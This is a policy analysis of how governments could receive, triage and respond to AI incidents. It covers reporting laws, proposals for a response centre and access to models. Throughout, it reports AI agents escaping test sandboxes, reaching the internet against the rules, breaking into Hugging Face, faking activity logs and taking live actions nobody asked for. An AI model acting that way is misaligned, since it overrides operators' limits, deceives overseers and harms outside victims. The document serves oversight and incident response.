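CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of voluntary practices the day after the task force's first formal meeting. These practices are the best evidence that anyone in government is preparing for misbehaving models. The work had been slow to start. Nearly ten months after the AI Action Plan asked for AI to become part of the government's incident response procedures, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST and CAISI presentation.

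The practices cover the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains their central term, "control incident". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the rules or security measures its operator uses to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A jailbreak generally doesn't count, because a person is steering the model. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

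Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had something to report well before the break-in at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, its staff saw the agent reaching the internet against the rules, which seems to qualify as a control incident. The improvised message board seems to qualify as at least a near miss. OpenAI would have made two reports about the events of early July, one to JFrog about the flaw and one to the agencies about the agents.

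The practices create channels for sharing such reports with all three agencies. Under the practices, the developer should also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before resuming. This is the start of a response procedure for misbehaving models, but the developer carries out nearly all of it. The practices do not appear to cover agents run by customers at all.

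It is too early to say whether developers will use the channels, but one encouraging case slightly predates them. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In another case, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed only in late September, a delay that no reporting channel could have shortened.

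GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators. The government evaluators can catch misbehaviour themselves because they have some access to models, but their job is to test models, not respond to emergencies.

The table compares the bodies by four functions of a response centre. Every entry in the containment column is a task that falls to the company that makes or runs the system, except the private AI-ISAC's claim to have response tools.

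| Body | Intake | Analysis | Containment | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISIRT, with CERT/CC | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, from anyone | Its own staff and university experts | Vendors patch, with its help | Public advisories |
| JCDC playbook | AI incidents and flaws, from partners | CISA | – | Partners |
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, from members | Member firms | Each firm changes its own models | Members only |
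| Government AI-ISAC | Not open; planned for threat information | – | – | Planned for infrastructure operators |
| Private AI-ISAC | Threat information | Claims round-the-clock monitoring | Claims response tools | Participating organisations |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found by AI | Validates, merges and ranks reports | Vendors patch, operators install | Through VINCE |
| White House task force | Process still in design | – | – | – |
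| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incidents and near misses, from developers | The developer | The developer | The three agencies |

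## Proposals for a dedicated centre

Under the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, a developer whose agent escapes its limits still investigates and contains the incident itself. Several published proposals would give more of this work to a public body. They generally call for serious incidents to be reported to government quickly, but differ on whether reporting should be compulsory and whether the body that receives the reports should be able to give orders.

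### Compulsory reporting

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has published one of the most detailed schemes. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US law with three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", an argument backed by test results that the model does not threaten national security. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in this argument.
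2. A developer that discovers an incident notifies a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. Once the danger has passed, the agency can demand records and access to the model to find the cause. It can then require all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

Ortega borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, which also require reports of near misses. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator had to report that a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard also covers near misses, but it depends on whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega objects that a developer's on-call staff may not know enough about, say, water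 treatment to judge that. They can more easily compare the event with a claim that the company has already written down. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) adds that a complicated definition takes time to apply while an attack continues.

In Ortega's example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. This counts as an incident because the developer had claimed that its safeguards could withstand jailbreaks. The developer phones the agency six hours after the discovery, and the agency warns the grid's operators and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency begins to look for the cause. It finds a new jailbreak and orders developers to test their models against similar ones before release.

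The definition would have suited the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that its test agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report the agent that its staff saw reach it around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. But Ortega's regime covers only publicly released models, and these agents were in internal tests. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to require them. Even then, a 24-hour deadline would have shortened the Medicare delay by about four weeks at most, because OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the breach.

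The definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But staff would then again have to judge how serious an event was, which Ortega wanted to avoid. A narrow claim can also be a problem, because a developer that says its safeguards withstand jailbreaks may have to report every successful jailbreak to the agency.

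Ortega's agency can compel developers to act after an incident, but during one it mainly coordinates. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to have powers during the emergency itself. Its September 2025 report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, concluded that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Centre wants a law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents and lets the government demand information from them, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Its plan is for the government as a whole more than for a single centre, and it takes its framework from Britain's approach to biological security, including regular exercises with the leading AI companies.

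### Advice and intelligence

Other proposals would start with expertise and information, and leave legal powers for later. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, into a "CAISI+" within the Department of Commerce. Its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council, and could call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. The annual budget would be $67–155 million, compared with CAISI's $10 million in mid-2025.

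CAISI+ could tell the President what a dangerous model can do, and it would have secure computers for examining the model's weights. The memo is much vaguer about how the centre would learn of an incident. It recommends that the White House study whether the centre needs an incident reporting system, with powers to demand evidence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. Until then, the centre would depend on voluntary agreements with developers. Its warnings would go to the White House, and the memo proposes no comparable channel for warning a company or a foreign agency that an AI agent has entered its systems.

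*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) focuses on how the government and AI companies could exchange secret information. It responds to a dispute in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models for over two weeks. According to Hersman, the two sides had no common set of facts and no agreed procedure. Her AI Threat Fusion Center would bring intelligence officers and company staff with security clearances together in classified facilities. The government would tell the companies what hostile states and terrorists were trying to do with AI. The companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and outputs, and what they had learned about their models' capabilities, without handing over identifiable user logs.

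Hersman models the centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from several agencies. She would keep the new centre out of law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, and bar the use of company data for punitive regulation. A legal safe harbour would limit companies' liability for what they report in good faith. Hersman points out that staying silent can currently be safer for a company, because it may face criminal charges under export control law if it passes on a finding about weapons. Companies and government would govern the centre jointly, though she does not say where it should be housed.

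Her article appeared on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. It deals with people who misuse models, and the information she lists may not cover an agent that misbehaves without a malicious user. The clearances would also limit who could help, since Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and consist of US citizens, with less sensitive versions of its reports for everyone else. That may be reasonable for biological weapons, but a centre that had to reach Services Australia within hours would also need a large unclassified operation.

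### Agreeing on the response beforehand

These designs assume that someone will recognise an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Experts also disagreed about the best warning signs. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise escalation procedures. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and provide channels for developers' employees to raise concerns. The report divides this work among developers, governments and AI safety institutes rather than assigning it to one centre.

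*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The paper therefore separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing immediately in resilience to restrict what such a system could attack. An emergency centre could do little about these cases once they had begun.

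*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) argues that developers have planned in detail how to prevent disasters but have barely planned how to respond to them together. One reason is that the company that pays for preparation gets only a small share of the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, players who did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped contributing enough to avoid crossing it, even though they wanted to avoid it. Mengesha expects AI developers to behave similarly as long as they cannot predict one another's responses.

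The paper's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and incompatible plans. A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and one that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. The registry is modelled partly on the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks quickly.

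The registry would not respond to incidents itself, but it might have helped in the Medicare case, because a plan for warning a foreign government would have exposed the lack of an agreed channel before OpenAI needed one. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, so the registry would need exercises to test those plans.

### Working out which capabilities matter

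Mengesha is also the lead author of *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026), which considers what a government would have to be able to do in an AI crisis, before deciding which body should do it. The researchers object to the usual practice of ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate the symptomless transmission of COVID-19. Because experts disagree widely about what will happen with AI and when, Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking for capabilities that would be useful in many different crises.

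The method begins with a scenario library covering four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each class has three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether few or many people have the capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe when several fit. This was meant to avoid the bias of an earlier American library, in which 12 of 15 scenarios concerned terrorism. The team acknowledges that the choice of axes is a judgement, but the method makes that choice visible to readers.

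A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters judge each capability in each scenario. Three questions have yes-or-no answers, which the authors call gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it?

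Raters also give scores from 1 to 3 for the capability's effectiveness (E) and externalities (X), the side effects of using it. Each scenario has a severity score (S), where 3 means existential. A decision rule then calculates the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | Conditions | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help without severe side effects |
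| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Changing the course of the crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Help that has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, in existential scenarios |

Suppose that shutting down a widely used model is the only way to stop a crisis, but would do lasting harm to hospitals that rely on it. The shutdown scores E = 3, N = 1 and X = 3. It passes the load-bearing rule but fails the no-regret rule, so a government has to decide which kind of protection it wants. None of the rules uses D, which shows whether the government must build the capability in advance.

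In a pilot, the team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. If these results hold, a coordinating body like CERT/CC would be useful in almost any AI crisis but would seldom decide the outcome by itself.

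Loss of control was the most demanding class of incident. Some of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. The gap between the capabilities needed and those a government could improvise was 62%, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The authors conclude that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". They make the same point about new laws requiring developers to report incidents, which depend on a recipient able to act on the reports.

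The paper calls these results illustrative and its set of assessments "arguably underpowered". The ratings are the authors' own, made without a panel of outside experts, and the paper does not claim that they are representative. It also notes that where no state has ever acted, a judgement about what would work is an informed guess. The figure of 12 needs particular care because the paper counts a function as "necessary" if another necessary function depends on it. If containment is necessary and depends on detection, for example, then detection is necessary too, so a response made up of successive steps will tend to produce a high number. The result is a good reason to check whether a centre's functions depend on one another, but it does not establish that a centre with 11 of them would be useless.

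The new study says that earlier work by RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others covers one class of threat in depth and ignores the rest. That seems unfair to one paper it cites, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examined the US government's readiness for three different scenarios. The new study is still broader, and it provides a procedure that others can repeat with better raters.

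### How the designs compare with CERT/CC

| Design | Who runs it | Who must report | What it may do | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National-security incident regime | An unnamed US agency | Developers, within 24 hours of discovery | Coordinate containment, investigate, order changes | Nuclear, aviation and laboratory rules |
| UK preparedness framework | UK government | AI companies, for serious incidents | Demand information, direct companies, restrict models | UK biological security |
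| CAISI+ | US Department of Commerce | Nobody yet | Test models, warn and advise the President | Possibly the NTSB's powers |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Government and companies jointly, host undecided | Nobody; companies get incentives | Share and analyse secrets, test models | National Counterterrorism Center |
| RAND's recommendations | Developers, governments and AI institutes | Governments to consider a duty | Detect, escalate and contain | – |
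| Scenario Response Registry | A public authority with an independent panel | Participants file plans in advance | Compare plans, reward good ones | Health, nuclear and infrastructure regimes |

None of these designs would host the centre at a neutral research institution, as CERT/CC is. The registry comes closest, because an independent panel with rotating members would choose its scenarios. Hersman would let companies help govern the centre, which might encourage them to report but would also give them influence over a body that may have to warn others about their models.

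Hersman and the Federation of American Scientists keep CERT/CC's voluntary reporting and advisory role, while Ortega and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience drop both. Hersman's design offers the strongest confidentiality, but CERT/CC normally keeps findings secret only until a publication date, whereas classified findings may have no such date. Ortega suggests a staffed 24-hour phone line, which CERT/CC had from the beginning, but neither Hersman nor the Federation describes one.

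The designs also give too little attention to reports from victims. CERT/CC accepts reports from anyone, whereas Ortega and Hersman rely mainly on developers to report incidents. Ortega concedes in a footnote that customers and other companies may also need a way to report. Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, though it was neither the developer nor, in this incident, the developer's customer.

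The proposals disagree most sharply about how reports should be used. Ortega's agency would use them to impose new safety rules, possibly also on the reporting company's competitors. Hersman wants a barrier between reports and punitive regulation so that companies will speak freely. A compulsory safety improvement need not be a punishment, but a company may see little difference if the improvement delays a product. In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the rules. Ortega describes this compromise but does not adopt it. The separation is easier to maintain in the months after a crash than in the first hours of an AI incident, when whoever can restrict a model needs to know what the investigators know.

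There is no agreement on the host either. The Federation chooses the Commerce Department, while *After Mythos*, a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would have the office that oversees US intelligence agencies centralise information on AI risks, working with CAISI. Hersman would begin with biological threats, because no established channel exists for sharing secrets about them. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot suggests that governments are less prepared for loss of control. Both could be right, since Hersman is concerned with warnings and the pilot covers the whole response, but a new centre with a limited budget would have to choose which threat to prioritise.

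Mengesha and colleagues also advise governments to name a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. This would settle who is in charge once the class is known, but a developer could still be unsure where to report. OpenAI's alert of 5 July, for example, could have gone to the lead for cyberattacks or the lead for loss of control.

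## Taking in reports and sorting them by urgency

A developer in OpenAI's position on 5 July may not know whether it has a software flaw or a misbehaving agent. With a single intake desk, it can report the problem without deciding which it is, because the centre's analysts can sort the report. They then have to check it, judge its urgency and pass it to someone who can act.

### The first message

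Developers have the logs, but victims, outside researchers or a developer's own staff may notice an incident first. California accepts reports from anyone. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and "may review" those from the public. A report from Hugging Face would have counted as one from the public, so the office would not have had to review it. A response centre should read every report, because the victim may be the only one to report an incident.

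SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they warn the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That list does not include the emergency office, which receives companies' reports, so a company and its employee may report the same event to different recipients.

California's form has four required fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's will have the same four. Neither law requires the sender to state who is affected or whether the incident is still going on. Having to explain why the incident qualifies could also delay an urgent report while lawyers draft an answer.

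Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what the government would need to know about the Hugging Face case, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Most of these answers take days or weeks to find. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a voluntary national reporting hub, recommend a form that allows as much information as possible but requires very little. For an emergency desk, the first message could cover:

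- how to reach the sender at any hour
- what happened, and whether it is still happening
- which outside people or systems it may affect
- traces that others could search for, such as server names and accounts
- what the sender has done to stop it

"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to every question except the first. Hugging Face could not identify the model that had attacked it, but its investigators found a server name that pointed to OpenAI.

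### Checking a report and setting its level

Analysts have to establish that the sender is genuine and that the event is real. They can verify the sender in minutes if they already have a number to call. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, requires each large developer to name three contacts for enquiries from government. A centre needs a similar list and should test it more often than New York's developers must renew theirs, which is every two years if nothing changes.

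Confirming the reported event takes longer than confirming that the sender is genuine. Services Australia's staff found OpenAI's email on a Friday and confirmed the vulnerability the following Tuesday. Once a centre knows the sender is genuine, it could recommend precautions that cause little disruption, such as saving logs and replacing passwords. It should have better evidence before asking anyone to shut down a widely used service. A report may still be correct even if the centre can't reproduce the agent's behaviour.

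The next step is to assign a severity level. The nuclear industry's international event scale, which runs from 0 to 7, covers failed safety layers as well as injuries and released radiation, so an event that hurt nobody can still get a serious rating. An AI scale should do the same. The scale below is an illustration, with cases from 2026 assigned to its levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example | First action |
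|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safeguard held against a worrying attempt | Agent tries to compromise the package service to reach spreadsheet files, 8 May | Analyst reads it within days |
| 2 | A safeguard failed, with no known victim | Agent reaches the internet against the rules, around 26 May | Analyst calls the developer the same day |
| 3 | Someone outside is affected, or weights are stolen | Medicare breach, once OpenAI had found it | Duty officer warns the victim within hours |
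| 4 | Serious harm is continuing or imminent | Agents inside Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | Duty officer calls everyone who can stop it |

The analyst should set the urgency level by the worst case the known facts allow, and lower it later if new facts are reassuring. The sender's own opinion is useful evidence but should not decide the level. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run did not need to be stopped although its agents were scanning the internal network. At levels 3 and 4, the duty officer needs authority to warn victims without asking permission, and to go straight to the developer's next contact if the first does not answer.

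### Duties to report

The table is current as of mid-November 2026. The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act.

| Rule and status | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
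| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reason to believe in it |
| EU AI Act, in force | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
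| EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign it | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | The same | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| CIRCIA, the US cyber reporting law, awaiting its final rule | Substantial cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, which report as victims | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
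| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Serious safety incidents at large developers | Not settled | Not settled |

Both states also require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to whichever authority suits the case, such as the police, so the office that collects incident reports may not be the first to hear of the most urgent incidents. A response centre would need a copy at the same time.

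New York's legislators had to bargain for the shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. The wording of that duty matters about as much as the number of days. A company still checking the facts, as OpenAI said it was in the Medicare case, could argue that California's 15 days have not started, whereas New York's deadline starts to run once the company has grounds to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

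The two laws set a high threshold for harm. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to California's emergency office until it had led to death or bodily injury, unless another trigger applied. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The government would probably learn of harm on that scale without a report.

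Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim. If both had applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York and by 27 August in California, well before it wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. But those reports would have gone to state offices. California's law lets its office pass reports to state bodies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or the companies affected.

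The European Code is better suited to emergencies because it sets deadlines by type of harm and separates the first notice from the full account. The developer updates its first report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar sequence for the US, with a simple notice first if a full report would distract from containment.

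Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted in June that the law still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could have the same problem. RadarFirst, which sells incident management software, expects debate over the bill's thresholds, definitions and deadlines to continue. If the bill passes, either state could accept a federal report in place of its own, provided the federal duty is at least roughly as strict, though New York would still require a copy.

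### Incidents inside a test

Neither state law limits reporting to released models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing and storing a model, and its form covers internal use. Even so, a deputy director of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

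Nobody died or suffered injury, so only the deception trigger could have applied. It has three conditions:

- *The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* In July Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.
- *This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* The test measured hacking skill, not deception, so this condition is arguably met.
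- *It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was small and a long way from mass casualties.

METR's finding, which came out in late August after the hearing, strengthens the case for reporting. The third condition could still defeat that case. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident indicates greater risk until someone has investigated it, and that reports are supposed to start such investigations.

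An earlier version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the break-in better. According to JD Supra, it required developers to report known or suspected increases in the risk of critical harm, including autonomous model behaviour and control failures, within the same 72-hour limit. New York's legislators replaced that definition with California's. The EU Code could also cover the break-in, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, but it is less clear that a developer must report an incident involving a model it has never put on the European market. If CIRCIA's final rule covers companies like Hugging Face, the victim will have to report a serious intrusion whether or not the attacking model has been released.

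The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are the only current US scheme written with such tests in mind. OpenAI has asked California to go further and make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would address the longest delays of 2026, which came while developers did not know what their agents had done. The amendment would help a response centre only if it also required reports of what the monitoring finds.

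### How many alarms are real

California has not yet decided how to sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the early choices that will shape the state's system for years. Sorting is difficult because serious reports can be rare. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 are serious, and its first screen catches 90% of the serious ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The screen would flag 9 serious reports along with about 50 others, and miss one serious report.

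| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not serious | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of about 58 escalated reports are serious, or 15%. The screen is fairly accurate, but non-serious reports outnumber serious ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the non-serious reports produces most of the escalations.

If the centre tightened the screen to catch 7 of the 10 serious reports and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, 41% of escalations would be real, but it would miss three serious incidents a year instead of one. If it loosened the screen to catch all 10 while flagging 15% of the rest, the real share would fall to about 6%, and staff would handle 100 more escalations to find one more serious incident. At two working days for each escalation, finding that incident would take 200 days, or roughly one analyst's year. An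 extra analyst is a small expense if the missed incident might be an agent loose in a hospital's network.

A loose first screen is therefore reasonable as long as an escalation only leads to phone calls and precautions. The centre needs a second check before it does anything drastic. Suppose this check passes 90% of the real alarms from the first screen and 10% of the false ones. About 8 real and 5 false alarms remain, so 62% of the remaining alarms are real. But the two checks have missed two of the ten serious incidents, which is a good reason to warn victims without waiting for the second check.

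The staff also need a way to discover their mistakes. Rereading 100 randomly chosen reports from the 941 that the first screen dismissed would have only about an 11% chance of finding the one serious report among them. Searching the dismissed reports for the model, account or method involved in each new incident would be more productive.

About 58 escalations a year is just over one a week, but they would not arrive evenly. OpenAI's search of its records had led to notices to more than 100 organisations by October. If each had contacted the centre, their reports could have exceeded a normal year's escalations. The desk should group reports by cause and open one case for all the victims, as Gold Eagle does when it merges duplicate reports of a software flaw.

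### The dispute over near misses

OpenAI's timeline provides the best argument for collecting reports of near misses, because it shows that an agent reached the internet more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Existing collections help little. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm from deployed systems and left out near misses.

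The usual objection is that near-miss reports would overwhelm the desk. Suppose that, in the invented example, a new duty to report near misses brings in 4,000 more reports, none of them serious. The same screen would then produce about 250 false alarms a year, and only 3.5% of escalations would be real. Handling the 200 extra escalations would take about two analysts, which a national centre could afford. The greater danger is that staff would stop taking alarms seriously because so few are real. Nobody knows whether 4,000 is realistic, since nobody has counted AI near misses across the industry.

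Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. California's Attorney General opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. That does not protect a company from action by the state itself, but a safe harbour might.

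A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Companies that monitor their agents closely will find more near misses than those that do not, and will appear more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, a company has a reason to skip the assessment. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, periodic reports instead of constant ones, and permission to anonymise and combine cases.

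Croxton and colleagues propose that reporting stay voluntary and that only the hub's staff know who made each report. Their model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator as a neutral third party. They would also give contributors fuller or earlier access to the hub's data. But reporters would be harder to keep anonymous in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots. If one developer reported a swarm of agents escaping from a hacking test, engineers at a rival company could probably guess which one it was. Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena point out that they attract more scrutiny than companies that stay quiet.

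Reports would still be nearly as useful without the company's name. A warning that agents had escaped a sealed test through a package service could have prompted Anthropic to check its own connections, whoever had sent it. Combining cases into totals would make reports much less useful, because other developers need to know the method. Periodic reporting could also be too slow, since a quarterly report of the 26 May event might not have arrived before the July break-in.

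A compromise would be to require developers to send a short notice within a day of noticing that an agent has crossed a boundary they believed was closed, even if no harm follows. They could report failed attempts in a monthly batch that describes the methods, with the company's name removed before the centre shares it. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had one day after noticing that its agent had reached the internet to report it, and would have included its agent's failed attempt on the package service on 8 May in the monthly batch.

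## Technical access to models, logs and staff

After a developer reports that an agent crossed a boundary, the centre's analysts need to find out what the agent did and whether it could happen again. With ordinary software, CERT/CC's analysts can often do this without the vendor's permission or special hardware. For example, they can install a mail server on a spare machine, send it the suspicious message and watch what happens.

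An AI response centre can examine its own copy of a frontier model only if the model is open-weight. Other frontier models run on their developers' servers, and the developers hold the records of what the models did. CERT/CC has a similar problem with software that runs only on the vendor's machines. Even a copy of an AI model would often not be enough to reproduce what an agent did. The centre would also need a great deal of computing power to rerun the model and search its logs, and in an emergency the developer may be the only one able to supply it.

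### What each kind of access can show

The table lists kinds of access, from what any customer has to records that even the developer may not hold. The last column shows what outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in received for the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI never released.

| Access | Can answer | Cannot answer | Investigators had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the reported jailbreak work now? | What could the model do without its filters? | No |
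| Interface with safeguards off | What is the model able to do? | What did it do in this incident? | No |
| Full transcripts, tool calls and reasoning text | What did the agents do, and what reasons did they write down? | Are the records complete and genuine? | Yes, for over 1,000 runs |
| Fine-tuning | Does a dangerous ability return after a little more training? | How did the developer's own training produce the behaviour? | No |
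| Activations or weights, on the developer's premises | Is a copy found elsewhere the stolen model? | What has the thief done with it? | No |
| Interviews and internal messages | What did staff know, and why did they carry on? | What happened that nobody noticed? | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Records of cloud and network providers | Where did the agent or the weights go? | Why did the agent go there? | No |

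If a model refuses a request through its public interface, an analyst can't tell whether the model itself declined or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters if the model is stolen, because the thieves will run it without the filter. The analyst can find out by testing the model with the filter switched off. But a test shows only how the model behaves during the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

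A transcript records one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and their results, and often the reasoning text the model wrote as it worked. The transcript is usually the best evidence of what happened. The reasoning text is weaker evidence of why, since a model's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Analysts can use it to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, which matters if someone has stolen the weights and can fine-tune the model too. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers use them to look for signs that a model has, for example, recognised a real target, without relying on what it writes. The methods are still immature, so a centre should expect clues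 rather than proof.

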